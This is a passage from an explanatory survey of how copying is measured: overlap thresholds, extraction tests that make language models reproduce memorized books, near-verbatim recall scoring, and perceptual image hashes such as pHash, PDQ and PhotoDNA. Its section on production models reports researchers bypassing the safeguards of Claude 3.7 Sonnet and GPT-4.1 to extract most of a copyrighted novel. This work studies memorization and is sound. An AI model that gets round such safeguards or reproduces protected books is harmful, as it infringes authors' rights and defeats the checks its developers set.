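Researchers also disagree about thresholds. *Anchored Decoding* counts an output as a copy if its ROUGE-L is above 0.4. *ParaPO* (2025), which trains models to recite less, uses 0.5 and divides the length of the subsequence by the length of the reference text alone. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *COPYBENCH*, use 0.8 for literal copying. If an output is as long as the reference text and scores 0.6, it is a copy by the first two standards but not the third. The copying rates reported in different papers are therefore hard to compare.

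### What a match of a given length can prove

A match is evidence of copying only if it would be unlikely by chance. Suppose someone who knows the preceding words has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each next word of a phrase. A seven-word phrase would then have a one-in-10-million chance of starting at any point in a text, and a trillion-word collection would contain it about 100,000 times by coincidence. A 20-word phrase would have about a one-in-100-million chance of appearing anywhere in the same collection by coincidence. This calculation is crude, because some words are far easier to guess than others. After the first few words of a standard license, the rest is almost certain, so a 20-word match there is only slightly stronger evidence of copying than a short one.

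Aerni and colleagues gave 3,696 ordinary requests, such as writing a travel blog or a tutorial, to chatbots from 2024 and checked the responses for text that also appeared online. Almost every response contained a matching run of 30 characters, as did almost every text by a human writer, so a match that short is not evidence of copying. About 2.5 percent of responses contained a matching run of 100 characters, and about 0.01 percent contained one of 1,000.

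Runs of around 50 characters are hard to judge because some are distinctive and others are stock phrases. "They had to be very careful not to let the German" appears on only a handful of web pages, while "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse" is a common expression. On average, such runs made up 7 to 15 percent of the models' responses, but that figure includes both kinds. Another experiment, which helps separate the two, had the models write news articles about events that happened after their training ended, so they could not have been reciting reports of those events. Their overlap was still more than half as high as for earlier events. Much of the overlap in news writing therefore seems to come from the conventions of the genre or from older articles.

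Very long matches are strong evidence that an output was derived from existing text. One model reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But a match can't show which copy the model learned from. If a novel and a website both quote the same old letter, an output containing the letter will match both. A long match also doesn't establish whether the wording is protected or whether the model's user had a right to it. Wikipedia, for instance, allows reuse with attribution.

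### Quotations, idioms and boilerplate

Ordinary writing contains a lot of legitimate repetition. Aerni and colleagues found that models often reproduced statements from interviews and lines from films. These were real copies, but short quotations are often lawful, so a program meant to find infringement would be wrong to flag many of them. Excluding everything inside quotation marks would also exclude the quotations that the models sometimes misattributed or did not attribute at all.

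Set phrases cause similar trouble. *Project Alexandria* (2025), which uses language models to extract the facts from scientific papers without their wording, examined the passages with the most shared 11-word runs and found that most of the identical segments were filler phrases common in scientific writing. An author's habits can also look like copying. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) compared two sets of reviews by the same human authors and found 58 exact matches, even though the reviews covered different topics. We should expect a model that imitates an author to repeat some of those favorite phrases.

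Code is especially repetitive because programmers often have only one sensible way to do something. In Aerni and colleagues' study, six of the nine longest matches contained code, although none of the requests was specifically about programming.

One remedy is to compare a model's overlap with that of people doing the same task. In Aerni and colleagues' study, the median human text had no 50-character match for short stories, explanations or movie reviews, but the average overlap for movie reviews was still high, at over 7 percent. The researchers checked the 135 reviews with an overlap of at least 80 percent and found that about 90 percent were copies, 101 of them from older reviews on the same site and 21 from reviews on other websites.

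Another possible remedy is to discard any match that appears in many places, but this could discard copies of protected text. The rule would work only if common text were unprotected, and a famous poem can appear on thousands of websites while still under copyright. Models also tend to memorize text that they have seen many times.

### Filters in use

While developing Copilot, its AI programming assistant, GitHub (2021) collected 453,780 suggestions that the tool had made to employees writing Python code. It searched Copilot's training data for matches of at least 60 "words," a count that included punctuation and brackets. The search flagged 473 suggestions. After removing repeats, the researcher examined the remaining 185 and classed 41 of them, or 22 percent, as recitations. The others were mostly long repetitive sequences, standard lists such as prime numbers, and obvious ways of doing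 a common task. Of the 41 recitations, 35 appeared in more than 100 files, so a rule that discarded widespread text would have missed most of them. One recitation was the GNU General Public License, which programmers are supposed to copy. Nobody examined the suggestions that the search had not flagged, so the study gives no figure for recall.

In June 2022, Copilot began offering users a filter that, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), blocked suggestions of 150 or more characters if they matched public code, ignoring whitespace. GitHub says the current version compares a suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters in all, with an index that covers only public repositories hosted on GitHub. The company refreshes the index only every few months. Copilot does not check code that a user has written or a suggestion that the user has altered. Matches typically occur in less than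 1 percent of suggestions.

If users select "Block," most Copilot products hide any suggestion with a match "or a near match," as GitHub puts it. If they select "Allow," Copilot can show the matching code's source and license, and the user, who can see whether the match is boilerplate, decides whether to use it. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) explains that the agent, which writes code on its own in the background, doesn't support blocking. It delivers the matching code and highlights it in a log, even for users who have chosen "Block."

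Speed probably explains much of this design. GitHub gives the search 10 to 20 milliseconds to check an index of billions of files. A slower comparison that recognized reworked code would delay every suggestion.

Less is publicly known about filters for prose. Aerni and colleagues noticed that Google's Gemini 1.5 sometimes returned an error labeled "RECITATION" and that OpenAI's models occasionally stopped mid-sentence. Publishers suing OpenAI describe its internal "Project Giraffe" as an effort to identify and block infringing outputs (Moreno, 2026, *Judge Seeks Clarity On OpenAI's 'Project Giraffe' For IP Suit*).

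*OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system that checks whether research papers are new. A language model looks for closely matching passages of 30 or more words, and a second program confirms that the passages appear in both papers. The system then shows them to a person without deciding whether they are plagiarism, because one paper may be an extended version of the other.

### Overlap scores and human judgment

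Recent comparisons of overlap measures with human judgment mostly concern plagiarism or creativity, which are related to copyright infringement but follow different rules. In Gupta and Pruthi's main study, 13 experts searched for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents. They judged 12 (24 percent) to be plagiarized, and the source papers' authors confirmed those judgments. Turnitin, a widely used plagiarism checker based on text matching, did not identify the source of any of the 12. It also found none of the sources for 36 of the papers that GPT-4o had deliberately disguised.

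That is a poor result for a plagiarism checker, but it doesn't show that Turnitin would miss copyright infringement as often. The experts were comparing research methods, which copyright does not protect. They were also told to assume plagiarism and look for it, and in four cases the source authors lowered the experts' scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. A fairer test would have readers judge copied expression in fiction.

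Researchers also treat unusual wording, which has little overlap with other text, as a sign of creativity. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this use with 26 professional writers, who gave 8,618 ratings of expressions from human and AI fiction. The writers were more likely to find expressions creative when the wording was rarer. But when they rated the quarter of expressions with the rarest wording, they did not find them creative about 91 percent of the time. About a quarter of the expressions they did find creative had more common wording than average, including "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers."

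Saakyan and colleagues did not test whether anything was copied, so their figures can't serve as error rates for a copying metric. The figures do suggest caution in using low overlap as evidence of originality. A model can avoid every familiar phrase by writing nonsense or by retelling someone else's story in new words.

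## Testing whether a language model can reproduce a work

The measures of shared wording require an existing output. In an extraction test, a researcher also generates the outputs, using prompts that should make a model reproduce a particular text if the model has memorized it. The result depends on both the model and the prompt, so it is weak evidence of what an ordinary user would see.

### The prefix-and-suffix test

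The standard test has four steps:

1. Take 100 tokens of text from the model's training data.
2. Split them into a prefix (the first 50 tokens) and a suffix (the next 50).
3. Give the model the prefix and let it write 50 more tokens.
4. Count a success if those tokens match the suffix exactly.

Researchers usually repeat this test with thousands of passages and report how often the model succeeds. The test suits base models, which continue whatever text they receive. Chatbots tend to reply to a passage instead of continuing it, so they often fail the test even on text they have memorized.

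A model may complete a short suffix because the wording is predictable, even if it has not memorized the passage. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. With 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.5 percent of the training passages and about 1.8 percent of the newer ones. It could not have memorized the newer ones, so predictable wording could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction. With 50-token suffixes, or about 37 English words, the rates were 0.74 percent and at most 0.04 percent. The researchers traced the one match behind the second figure to text that had been in the training data after all.

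A long match does not show that a model learned the text in training if the prompt already contained that text. Any capable chatbot can reproduce the first line of a novel when a user types the line and asks the chatbot to repeat it. OLMo 2's chat version repeated 3,000 training passages and 3,000 unseen passages equally well. Testers can detect this mistake by comparing results on training and unseen text, even if they don't know what caused it.

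### From yes or no to a probability

In the standard test, the model picks the most probable token at every step, a method known as greedy decoding, so each passage gets a single yes or no. In ordinary use, models usually pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and the same prompt can produce different outputs. Probabilistic extraction measures the chance that one such output reproduces the suffix:

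p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the suffix's first token after the prefix, p₂ is the probability of its second token after the prefix and the first token, and so on. A researcher can find p without generating any text, because running the whole passage through the model once gives the probability of every token. This requires access to those probabilities, which makers of commercial models typically don't provide.

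Because p is the product of 50 token probabilities, it is small even when each token is likely. If every token in the suffix had a probability of 90 percent, p would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. For p to reach 0.1 percent, the tokens need a geometric mean probability of about 87 percent.

A small p can still matter if someone makes many attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

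1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p, the chance of success on each attempt, is 1 percent, 100 attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success. When p is 0.1 percent, 100 attempts give about a 10 percent chance, and it takes about 3,000 to reach 95 percent. Someone who doesn't already have the book also couldn't tell which of the 3,000 outputs was correct.

### Books in open-weight models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) computed these probabilities for 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, an unauthorized collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train its Llama models. The researchers picked 100 at random and chose the rest themselves, including popular titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

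For each book, they moved a 100-token window forward 10 characters at a time and calculated p at each position. They counted a suffix as extracted if p was at least 0.1 percent. A book's extraction coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted suffix. The table shows how coverage falls as the required probability rises. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

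| Model | Book | p at least 1% | p at least 10% | p at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
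| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models trained on Books3, so training on a book doesn't guarantee that a model will memorize it. Most models had memorized little of most books. But at the 0.1 percent threshold, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Harry Potter* was about 96 percent, while it could reproduce only about 0.6 percent of passages drawn at random from Books3. J. K. Rowling could accurately quote the first figure and a company the second, but the first is more relevant to infringement because courts decide infringement one work at a time.

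High coverage doesn't mean that someone could extract the book this way, because the tester must supply the 50 tokens before each suffix and so needs half the book to recover the other half. Cooper and colleagues therefore tested whether Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce *Harry Potter* from the start of its first line, "Mr. and Mrs. D". They had the model continue from its own output, searching for high-probability text instead of sampling randomly. The only other text they supplied was the next chapter heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is identical. They describe this as an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

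To check that they were not counting lucky guesses, the researchers ran the same test on books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1 was trained. In one of these novels, every suffix had a probability below a trillionth of the 0.1 percent threshold, except in the copyright notice and some popular quotations. The threshold is therefore a very cautious test for memorization.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues set a threshold for counting passages as memorized for each of four books in Books3. They found a newer book by the same author and used the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any passage of the newer book's own prose. The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3 percent of the book could be extracted word for word with a 95 percent chance of success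 within 100,000 attempts per passage. For a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, the same chance of success would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts.

The 68.5 percent figure is evidence about what the model has stored, while the 12.3 percent figure is closer to what a developer who screens outputs needs to know. The ease of extraction may also affect the model's own legal status. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect courts to find that a model contains a copy only if the work is easy to extract.

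### Allowing for small differences

An exact-match test records a failure if even one comma differs. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. When Llama 1 13B receives the prefix of a passage, its greedy continuation differs slightly from the novel, so the passage fails the test. But the exact suffix has a probability of 14.3 percent, so it would appear about once in every seven attempts. Near-copies within five token edits of the original have a combined probability of at least 71.6 percent, so most outputs would contain a nearly exact copy of the suffix.

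Calculating that combined probability directly is impractical because there are too many near-copies to check. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with at most two tokens substituted, and allowing insertions and deletions adds many more. A researcher could instead generate outputs and count the near-copies, but for a passage near the 0.1 percent threshold, a reliable estimate requires about 100,000 outputs.

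Decoding-constrained beam search explores only the continuations likely to hold most of the probability. At each step, the program extends the 20 most probable partial continuations with each of the 40 tokens that the model's sampling rule allows, then keeps the 20 most probable results. At the last step, it instead keeps all the extensions, up to 800 complete continuations, with the exact probability of each. It then adds up the probabilities of those within five token edits of the true suffix. The total is a lower bound because the search may have discarded other near-copies. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 outputs.

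The researchers applied it to 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B. The table gives the share of passages that count as extracted under each rule.

| | Exact match only | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy continuation matches | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability is at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The usual test, in the upper left, finds less than a quarter of the passages found by the most inclusive test. Rates for Wikipedia passages written after the model's training stayed near zero under all four tests, so looser matching alone probably does not explain the higher figures.

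The gap can be much wider for a novel. In *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 overlapping passages passed the threshold for Llama 2 70B only when near-copies counted. For 1,289 of them, the exact text had a probability of zero. This happens when even one token of the original is not among the 40 that the sampling rule allows at that point, because the token probabilities are multiplied together. In one case, the near-copies had a combined probability of about 78 percent, and the difference was an added space after a dash, which no reader would think made the passage less of a copy.

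### Near-verbatim recall for whole books

Researchers can usually see only the text that a commercial model returns. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four such models the opening words of a book and asked them to continue. If a model's reply was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more without giving it any more of the book. They then compared everything the model had written with the book.

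A copy of this length contains many small differences, and an exact comparison would break it into fragments. The researchers' measure, near-verbatim recall, joins the fragments and discards those that are too short:

1. Find the longest run of words that the book and the output share, then repeat the search in the text on either side of it. This gives a series of matching blocks in the same order in both texts.
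2. Merge neighboring blocks if at most two words separate them in each text and the two gaps differ by no more than one word.
3. Drop any block shorter than 20 words.
4. Merge again, now allowing gaps of up to 10 words that differ by no more than three.
5. Drop any block shorter than 100 words.

near-verbatim recall = words in the remaining blocks ÷ words in the book

When two blocks merge, only the matching words count, not the words between them. Suppose an output contains 60 words from the book, one changed word, and then another 45 words from the book. The two blocks merge into one of 105 words, and all 105 count. If the second block had only 35 words, the merged block would have 95 and be too short to count, although a reader would call both passages copied.

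The rules can also miss copying on a much larger scale. An output could reproduce an entire novel, changing three words after every 19, and score zero even though 86 percent of the words were unchanged. The gaps would be too wide for the first merge to join the blocks, and the first filter would remove every block for being too short. A 90-word poem would also score zero, even if the model reproduced it perfectly.

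Ahmed and colleagues accept such misses because they want every match they count to be strong evidence of memorization. They did not know what the models had trained on, so each match had to be evidence both that the text was in the training data and that the model had memorized it. A match of 100 words could hardly be a coincidence. They also tried less strict settings and considered some of them reasonable, but reported the strictest one that still joined passages broken up by punctuation.

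The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The researchers bypassed the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. The other two models complied with the initial request without a bypass.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
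| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Extraction worked unusually well on *Harry Potter*. The study covered 13 books, most of them chosen because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily, but most experiments recovered 10 percent or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94 percent of four books, two of them still under copyright in the United States. As a control, the researchers tried a novel from July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and no model got past the opening. That result is reassuring, but the control never reached the stage where near-verbatim recall is calculated. The argument against false positives at that stage therefore depends on the 100-word minimum.

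The table does not rank the models, because Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the settings separately for each one to recover as much text as they could, and they mostly report the best single run. GPT-4.1's low score reflects a refusal to continue after the first chapter. When the researchers supplied the first sentence of every chapter and made more attempts, they recovered more text. The figures apply only to the versions tested in August and September 2025, and all four companies have released newer models since.

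A low percentage can also mean a lot of copying. GPT-4.1's 4.0 percent of *Harry Potter* is about 3,200 words. Grok 3's 1.3 percent of *A Game of Thrones*, a much longer book, is about 3,700 words.

GPT-4.1 scored zero for near-verbatim recall of *A Game of Thrones*, yet its output retold the opening scene, in which the knight Ser Waymar faces pale, inhuman attackers in a forest. The researchers noticed reused characters, plot elements and themes in the unmatched text from all four models, although they only inspected samples by hand. Near-verbatim recall measures only literal copying, so a score of zero does not rule out non-literal copying.

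### Adding up short matches

A much looser measure can produce equally striking percentages. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that modified versions of three commercial models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of some copyrighted books. They counted a word of the book as reproduced if it was part of any run of five or more words that also appeared in an output, and they pooled the matches from 100 outputs for each excerpt.

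Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that this procedure is invalid. Cooper, who also co-wrote the near-verbatim recall study, published the critique after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about citing the paper in lawsuits. Cooper objects that a five-word run such as "two cups on the table" can easily arise by chance, especially when the outputs for a book total about 100 times its length. Cooper also objects that the prompts described the passages, so a model could have rebuilt short phrases from words in the prompt. The procedure discards five-word runs that also appear in the prompt, but it can't detect runs that rearrange the prompt's words.

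The paper's own results support the first objection for most books. Cooper points out that 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model had coverage of 20 to 51 percent even though no output shared a run of more than 20 words with its own excerpt. Cooper also complains that the paper does not report how long the matches were, but one version of the paper does. In the larger of its two main sets of experiments, about 77 percent of the covered words came from runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6 percent came from runs of 50 or more.

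The average includes some real extraction, however. GPT-4o reproduced 69 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words. The longest run from any single output was more than 460 words, and Cooper accepts that the long runs are genuine. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* also includes two controls that compare books with unrelated text, and chance matches in these were well below the main results. But the controls can't show how much wording came from the prompts, because the prompts for an unrelated book don't describe the book under test. Cooper proposes running the whole procedure on books that came out after the models' training, which would address both objections.

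A 100-word minimum suits a researcher telling a court that a model has memorized a book. A developer looking for any recognizable passages could use a shorter minimum to select outputs for people to check.

### Prompts and ordinary use

Extraction tests give a lower bound on what a model has memorized. A test can fail because the model didn't memorize the text, but also because the prompt was wrong, a safeguard blocked the output or the matching rule was too strict. Near-verbatim recall, for example, can miss passages that a model reproduces in the wrong order.

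The result can depend on how much text the tester supplies. Cooper and colleagues found that about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes, and nearly 80 percent was extractable from the same weights with 800-token prefixes. The result can also depend on how the tester accesses the model. Ahmed and colleagues recovered the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* through the ChatGPT website, but could not reliably do so through OpenAI's interface for programmers.

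Users may see less copying than a lower bound on memorization suggests, because most people don't paste in the first half of a passage and ask for the rest. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared the two situations using three models with public training data, including OLMo 3 32B, and searched that data for every match. Some prompts were the first 50 tokens of training documents, and others were natural sentences that did not appear in the training data.

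The longest match in an output averaged 25 to 32 tokens after the training prefixes and 13 to 18 after the natural sentences. Between 0.14 and 0.52 percent of the outputs after training prefixes were at least 50 tokens long and appeared in full in a training document, compared with at most 0.03 percent after natural sentences.

The pattern changed when the researchers gave the models no prompt or only one common word. In three of the four combinations of model and training data, the models then reproduced about as much training text as they did after the training prefixes, or more. Most of this text was licenses, code and templates that occur many times in the data. A test with training prefixes would underestimate this kind of repetition, but filtration would probably remove much of it from a copyright case.

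Barmina and colleagues tested models that continue text instead of answering questions, and they did not use a sample of real requests. Aerni and colleagues gave chatbots ordinary requests, which are closer to normal use, but neither study shows how often users receive passages from a particular novel. A company could estimate that by searching a large sample of its chatbot's real conversations for the novel's text.

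## Matching images with perceptual hashes

Programs that search for copied images usually reduce each picture to a short code, called a hash, and compare the codes. Comparing the files themselves doesn't work, because saving a picture again as a smaller JPEG changes almost every byte, although a viewer may notice no difference.

Perceptual hashes are designed to give similar-looking pictures similar codes, so that a program can measure how far apart two pictures are by counting the bits (zeros and ones) that differ. Most hashes in computing are instead cryptographic. SHA-256, a common one, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing one bit of the file produces a completely different code. Cole (2026) explains in *Similarity at scale* that this makes cryptographic hashes good for checking that a file is exactly the one expected. It also makes them useless for finding a copy that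 someone has resized.

### A 64-bit hash, step by step

One of the simplest perceptual hashes is dHash, or "difference hash," which *Duplicate image detection with perceptual hashing in Python* credits to Neal Krawetz's work on photo forensics. The 64-bit version has four steps:

1. Shrink the picture to 9 pixels wide and 8 pixels high.
2. Remove the color, which leaves one brightness value for each pixel.
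3. Compare each pixel with its neighbor on the right. A row of nine pixels gives eight comparisons.
4. Write 1 if the left pixel is brighter and 0 if it isn't. Eight rows of eight comparisons give 64 bits.

Suppose the brightness values in the top row are 52, 60, 71, 90, 88, 80, 95, 110 and 104. The first pixel is darker than the second, so the first bit is 0, and the whole row becomes 00011001. Making the entire picture 10 points brighter would not change any bits, because the hash depends only on the comparisons. Heavy compression might change the values to 53, 60, 70, 88, 89, 81, 94, 111 and 103. The fourth pixel is now slightly darker than the fifth, so the row becomes 00001001.

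The Hamming distance between two codes of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. The two rows here differ only in the fourth bit, so their distance is 1. If the other seven rows stay the same, the two pictures are 1 bit apart out of 64. Researchers often divide the distance by the length of the code, which gives 0.016. For unrelated pictures, each bit has roughly a 50% chance of differing, so a typical distance is about 32 bits, or 0.5.

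Flipping the picture left to right changes the original row from 00011001 to 01100111. Six of the eight positions differ, even though a person would recognize the flipped picture at once.

### pHash and PDQ

pHash uses broad patterns of light and dark instead of neighboring pixels. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026), which scores images extracted from AI systems partly by their pHash distance from the originals, starts by shrinking each picture to 32 by 32 gray pixels. The program then applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a sum of wave patterns ranging from wide bands to fine detail. It keeps the 64 coarsest patterns and writes 1 for each one whose value is above the median and 0 for the rest. JPEG compression mostly discards fine detail, so it leaves these bits largely alone.

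PDQ uses the same principle but produces a longer hash. Facebook, now Meta, released it in 2019 to find copies of harmful pictures. *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (Facebook, 2019) says that PDQ draws on pHash. PDQ converts the picture to brightness values, blurs it, reduces it to 64 by 64 pixels and applies the same transform, but it keeps 256 patterns. It also gives each picture a quality score, because a nearly blank image has too few features for a reliable hash.

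Meta's technical paper, as quoted on the programming site pkg.go.dev, lets system builders choose the threshold but reports good results with a maximum distance of 30 or 20 bits, or less. With a threshold of 30, two pictures match if at least 226 of their 256 bits agree.

Researchers agree less on a threshold for pHash. *Abstract Images Have Different Levels of Retrievability Per Reverse Image Search Engine* (2022) treats two pictures as the same if their hashes are within 5 bits of each other, while pHash's *Design & Validation*, by the hash's developers, suggests 22. In a large independent test, the hashes of unrelated pictures averaged about 31 bits apart, with a standard deviation of about 4. If those distances follow a bell curve, roughly 2 percent of unrelated pairs would fall within 22 bits, and searching 300,000 pictures would return thousands of false matches. A threshold of 22 may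 still be fine for a small collection.

### Which edits a hash can survive

McKeown and Buchanan (2022) reported that test in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*. They took a million photographs from Flickr, edited 250,000 of them in seven ways, and measured the distance between each original and its edited copy. The table converts their averages to bits.

| Edited copy compared with original | pHash (of 64 bits) | PDQ (of 256 bits) |
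|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality reduced to 30% | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Enlarged to 150% | 0.1 | 6.1 |
| 96-pixel thumbnail | 1.6 | 18.5 |
| Small watermark | 7.9 | 26.3 |
| 5% cropped from every side | 10.8 | 83.3 |
| 30-pixel black border | 17.0 | 101.1 |
| Mirrored | 31.4 | 127.4 |
| *Two unrelated pictures* | 31.4 | 128.0 |

Both hashes can find a known picture after someone has resized or recompressed it, as they were designed to. Cropping and borders cause trouble because they move everything in the picture, and the hashes depend on where the light and dark areas are. After mirroring, the average copy was about as far from its original as a random photograph would be. Zauner, Steinebach and Hermann (2011) had already found in *Rihamark* that none of the image hashes they tested could handle a horizontal flip.

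Raising the threshold only helps up to a point. The average bordered copy is 101 bits from its original under PDQ. If distances between unrelated pictures follow a bell curve, then in a collection of 300,000 unrelated pictures about 150 would be at least that close. It would work better to hash several versions of each picture, such as a mirrored one and one without its border. *Needle In A Haystack, Fast* (2022) describes a hash that resists cropping by giving each picture several codes and accepting a match between any two of them. Extra codes also give unrelated pictures more chances to match. (Some newer hashes use a neural network trained for the task, and the one in McKeown and Buchanan's test coped much better with crops and borders.)

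Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, ran a similar test for the Australian Federal Police on 225,887 images from child-exploitation investigations. With the threshold at 30, PDQ matched 99.96 percent of the pictures after a change of file format. It missed just over half of them after the researchers added an opaque logo a quarter as wide as the picture's shorter side. Cropping away less than 5 percent pushed hash distances past the threshold, and cropping about 20 percent left them close to random.

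The two studies mostly agree, although their watermark results look different at first. McKeown and Buchanan's watermark was only a tenth of the picture's height, yet the average distance was still 26 bits, close to the threshold, so PDQ must have missed many of those copies too.

### False matches

A hash can also match pictures that aren't copies. In *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, Steinebach (2024) measured this for PhotoDNA, a Microsoft hash that many platforms and police forces use to find known images of child sexual abuse. PhotoDNA describes a picture with 144 numbers instead of bits, so its distances are on a different scale from PDQ's.

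One test used 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses, which is a hard case. Steinebach checked how many edited copies still matched their originals and how many photographs falsely matched another in the set.

| Maximum distance for a match | Copies found after heavy compression | Copies found after cropping 9 rows and columns | Copies found after cropping 19 rows and columns | Photographs with a false match |
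|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 | 99.6% | 56.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 225 | 99.9% | 96.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 100% | 99.9% | 38.4% | 0.6% |

The photographs were 400 pixels on their longer side, so even the larger crop removed only a narrow strip from two edges. A user who wants to catch such crops must accept false matches and would still miss most of the copies at 300.

Steinebach also compared 600 randomly chosen photographs with a varied collection of 160,000. The closest pair was a color and a black-and-white version of the same photograph. The next closest pair appeared to come from one series, taken moments apart. So false matches come mainly from pictures that look alike, and their number depends on the collection as well as the hash. A catalog of product photographs would probably produce far more false matches than a collection of holiday snapshots. Two similar product photographs may be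 independent creations, so a match between them would not show copying.

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American nonprofit, has claimed that PhotoDNA's false-positive rate is below one in a trillion, with fewer than 2 percent of copies missed. Steinebach doubts this and suspects the figure mixes measurement with mathematical assumptions. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a hash that makes no mistakes in 2,000 independent checks could still have a true error rate as high as about 0.15 percent. Supporting the one-in-a-trillion claim would take around three trillion such checks without a mistake.

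### New pictures of old characters

*Abstract Images* describes perceptual hashes as a stand-in for human evaluation of similarity, but none of these tests measured how similar the pictures looked to people. McKeown and Buchanan, Dalins and colleagues, and Steinebach all counted a match as correct if one file came from the other. Studies that compare hash distance with human ratings appear to be rare, so there is no good estimate of how closely the two agree. The mirrored photographs suggest that they agree poorly when an edit moves parts of the picture.

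pHash's developers are modest about what their hash measures. They call it an ID for an image and say it is "insufficient to consider image similarity in any semantically meaningful way." A picture of Super Mario running and another of him sleeping have light and dark areas in different places, so their hashes would probably be as far apart as those of two unrelated pictures. A stranger in Mario's pose against the same background might be a closer match. The Miles Davis tattoo would probably be far from Sedlik's photograph as well, since an arm has replaced the black background.

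Hash distances are less predictable for redrawings and for scenes re-rendered by an image generator. If the generator reproduces a film still with nearly the same layout, the hashes could be close even though every pixel is new. If it moves the camera slightly, the hash changes much as it would after a crop. The three evaluations used edited copies of photographs, so their error rates don't apply to generated scenes.

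A small distance between hashes is therefore good evidence that a generated image reproduces a known picture, once someone has checked for lookalikes, but a large distance is very weak evidence that the image is original.

### Searching a billion images

When copies are rare, precision falls even for a very accurate hash. Suppose a platform checks a billion images against its reference collection, using a hash that detects 90 percent of true copies and wrongly flags one in a million of the other images.

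| True copies in the billion | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | about 1,000 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 900 | about 1,000 | 47% |
| 100 | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |

To make 90 percent of flags correct when there are only 100 copies, the platform would need a false-positive rate of one in 100 million. It could lower the maximum distance, but then it would miss more edited copies. With only 1,090 flags, it would be easier to have people look at them all.

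Human review becomes impractical at higher error rates. If 0.3 percent of images had a false match, as in the cheerleader test at a threshold of 225, a billion images would produce three million false flags.

The table assumes that "one in a million" is the chance of a false match when the platform checks an image against the entire collection, but researchers often measure errors for single pairs of images. If the chance of error were one in a million for each pair, an unrelated image would have about a 26 percent chance of matching at least one of 300,000 reference images, assuming the errors are independent. The platform would flag roughly 260 million images by mistake.

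### What YouTube's Content ID data show

The largest public record of automated copyright matching comes from Content ID, YouTube's system for finding reused material in uploaded videos. Copyright owners supply reference files, which YouTube turns into digital fingerprints and compares with uploads. If an upload matches even a segment of a reference file, Content ID automatically creates a claim. According to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*, the claim can block the video, run advertisements on it or track its viewing figures, depending on the owner's settings.

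Content ID checks audio as well as images for matches, so a holiday video can receive a claim because of a song in the background. Its results are therefore only indirect evidence about image hashes, but they show that a platform may learn little about its own errors.

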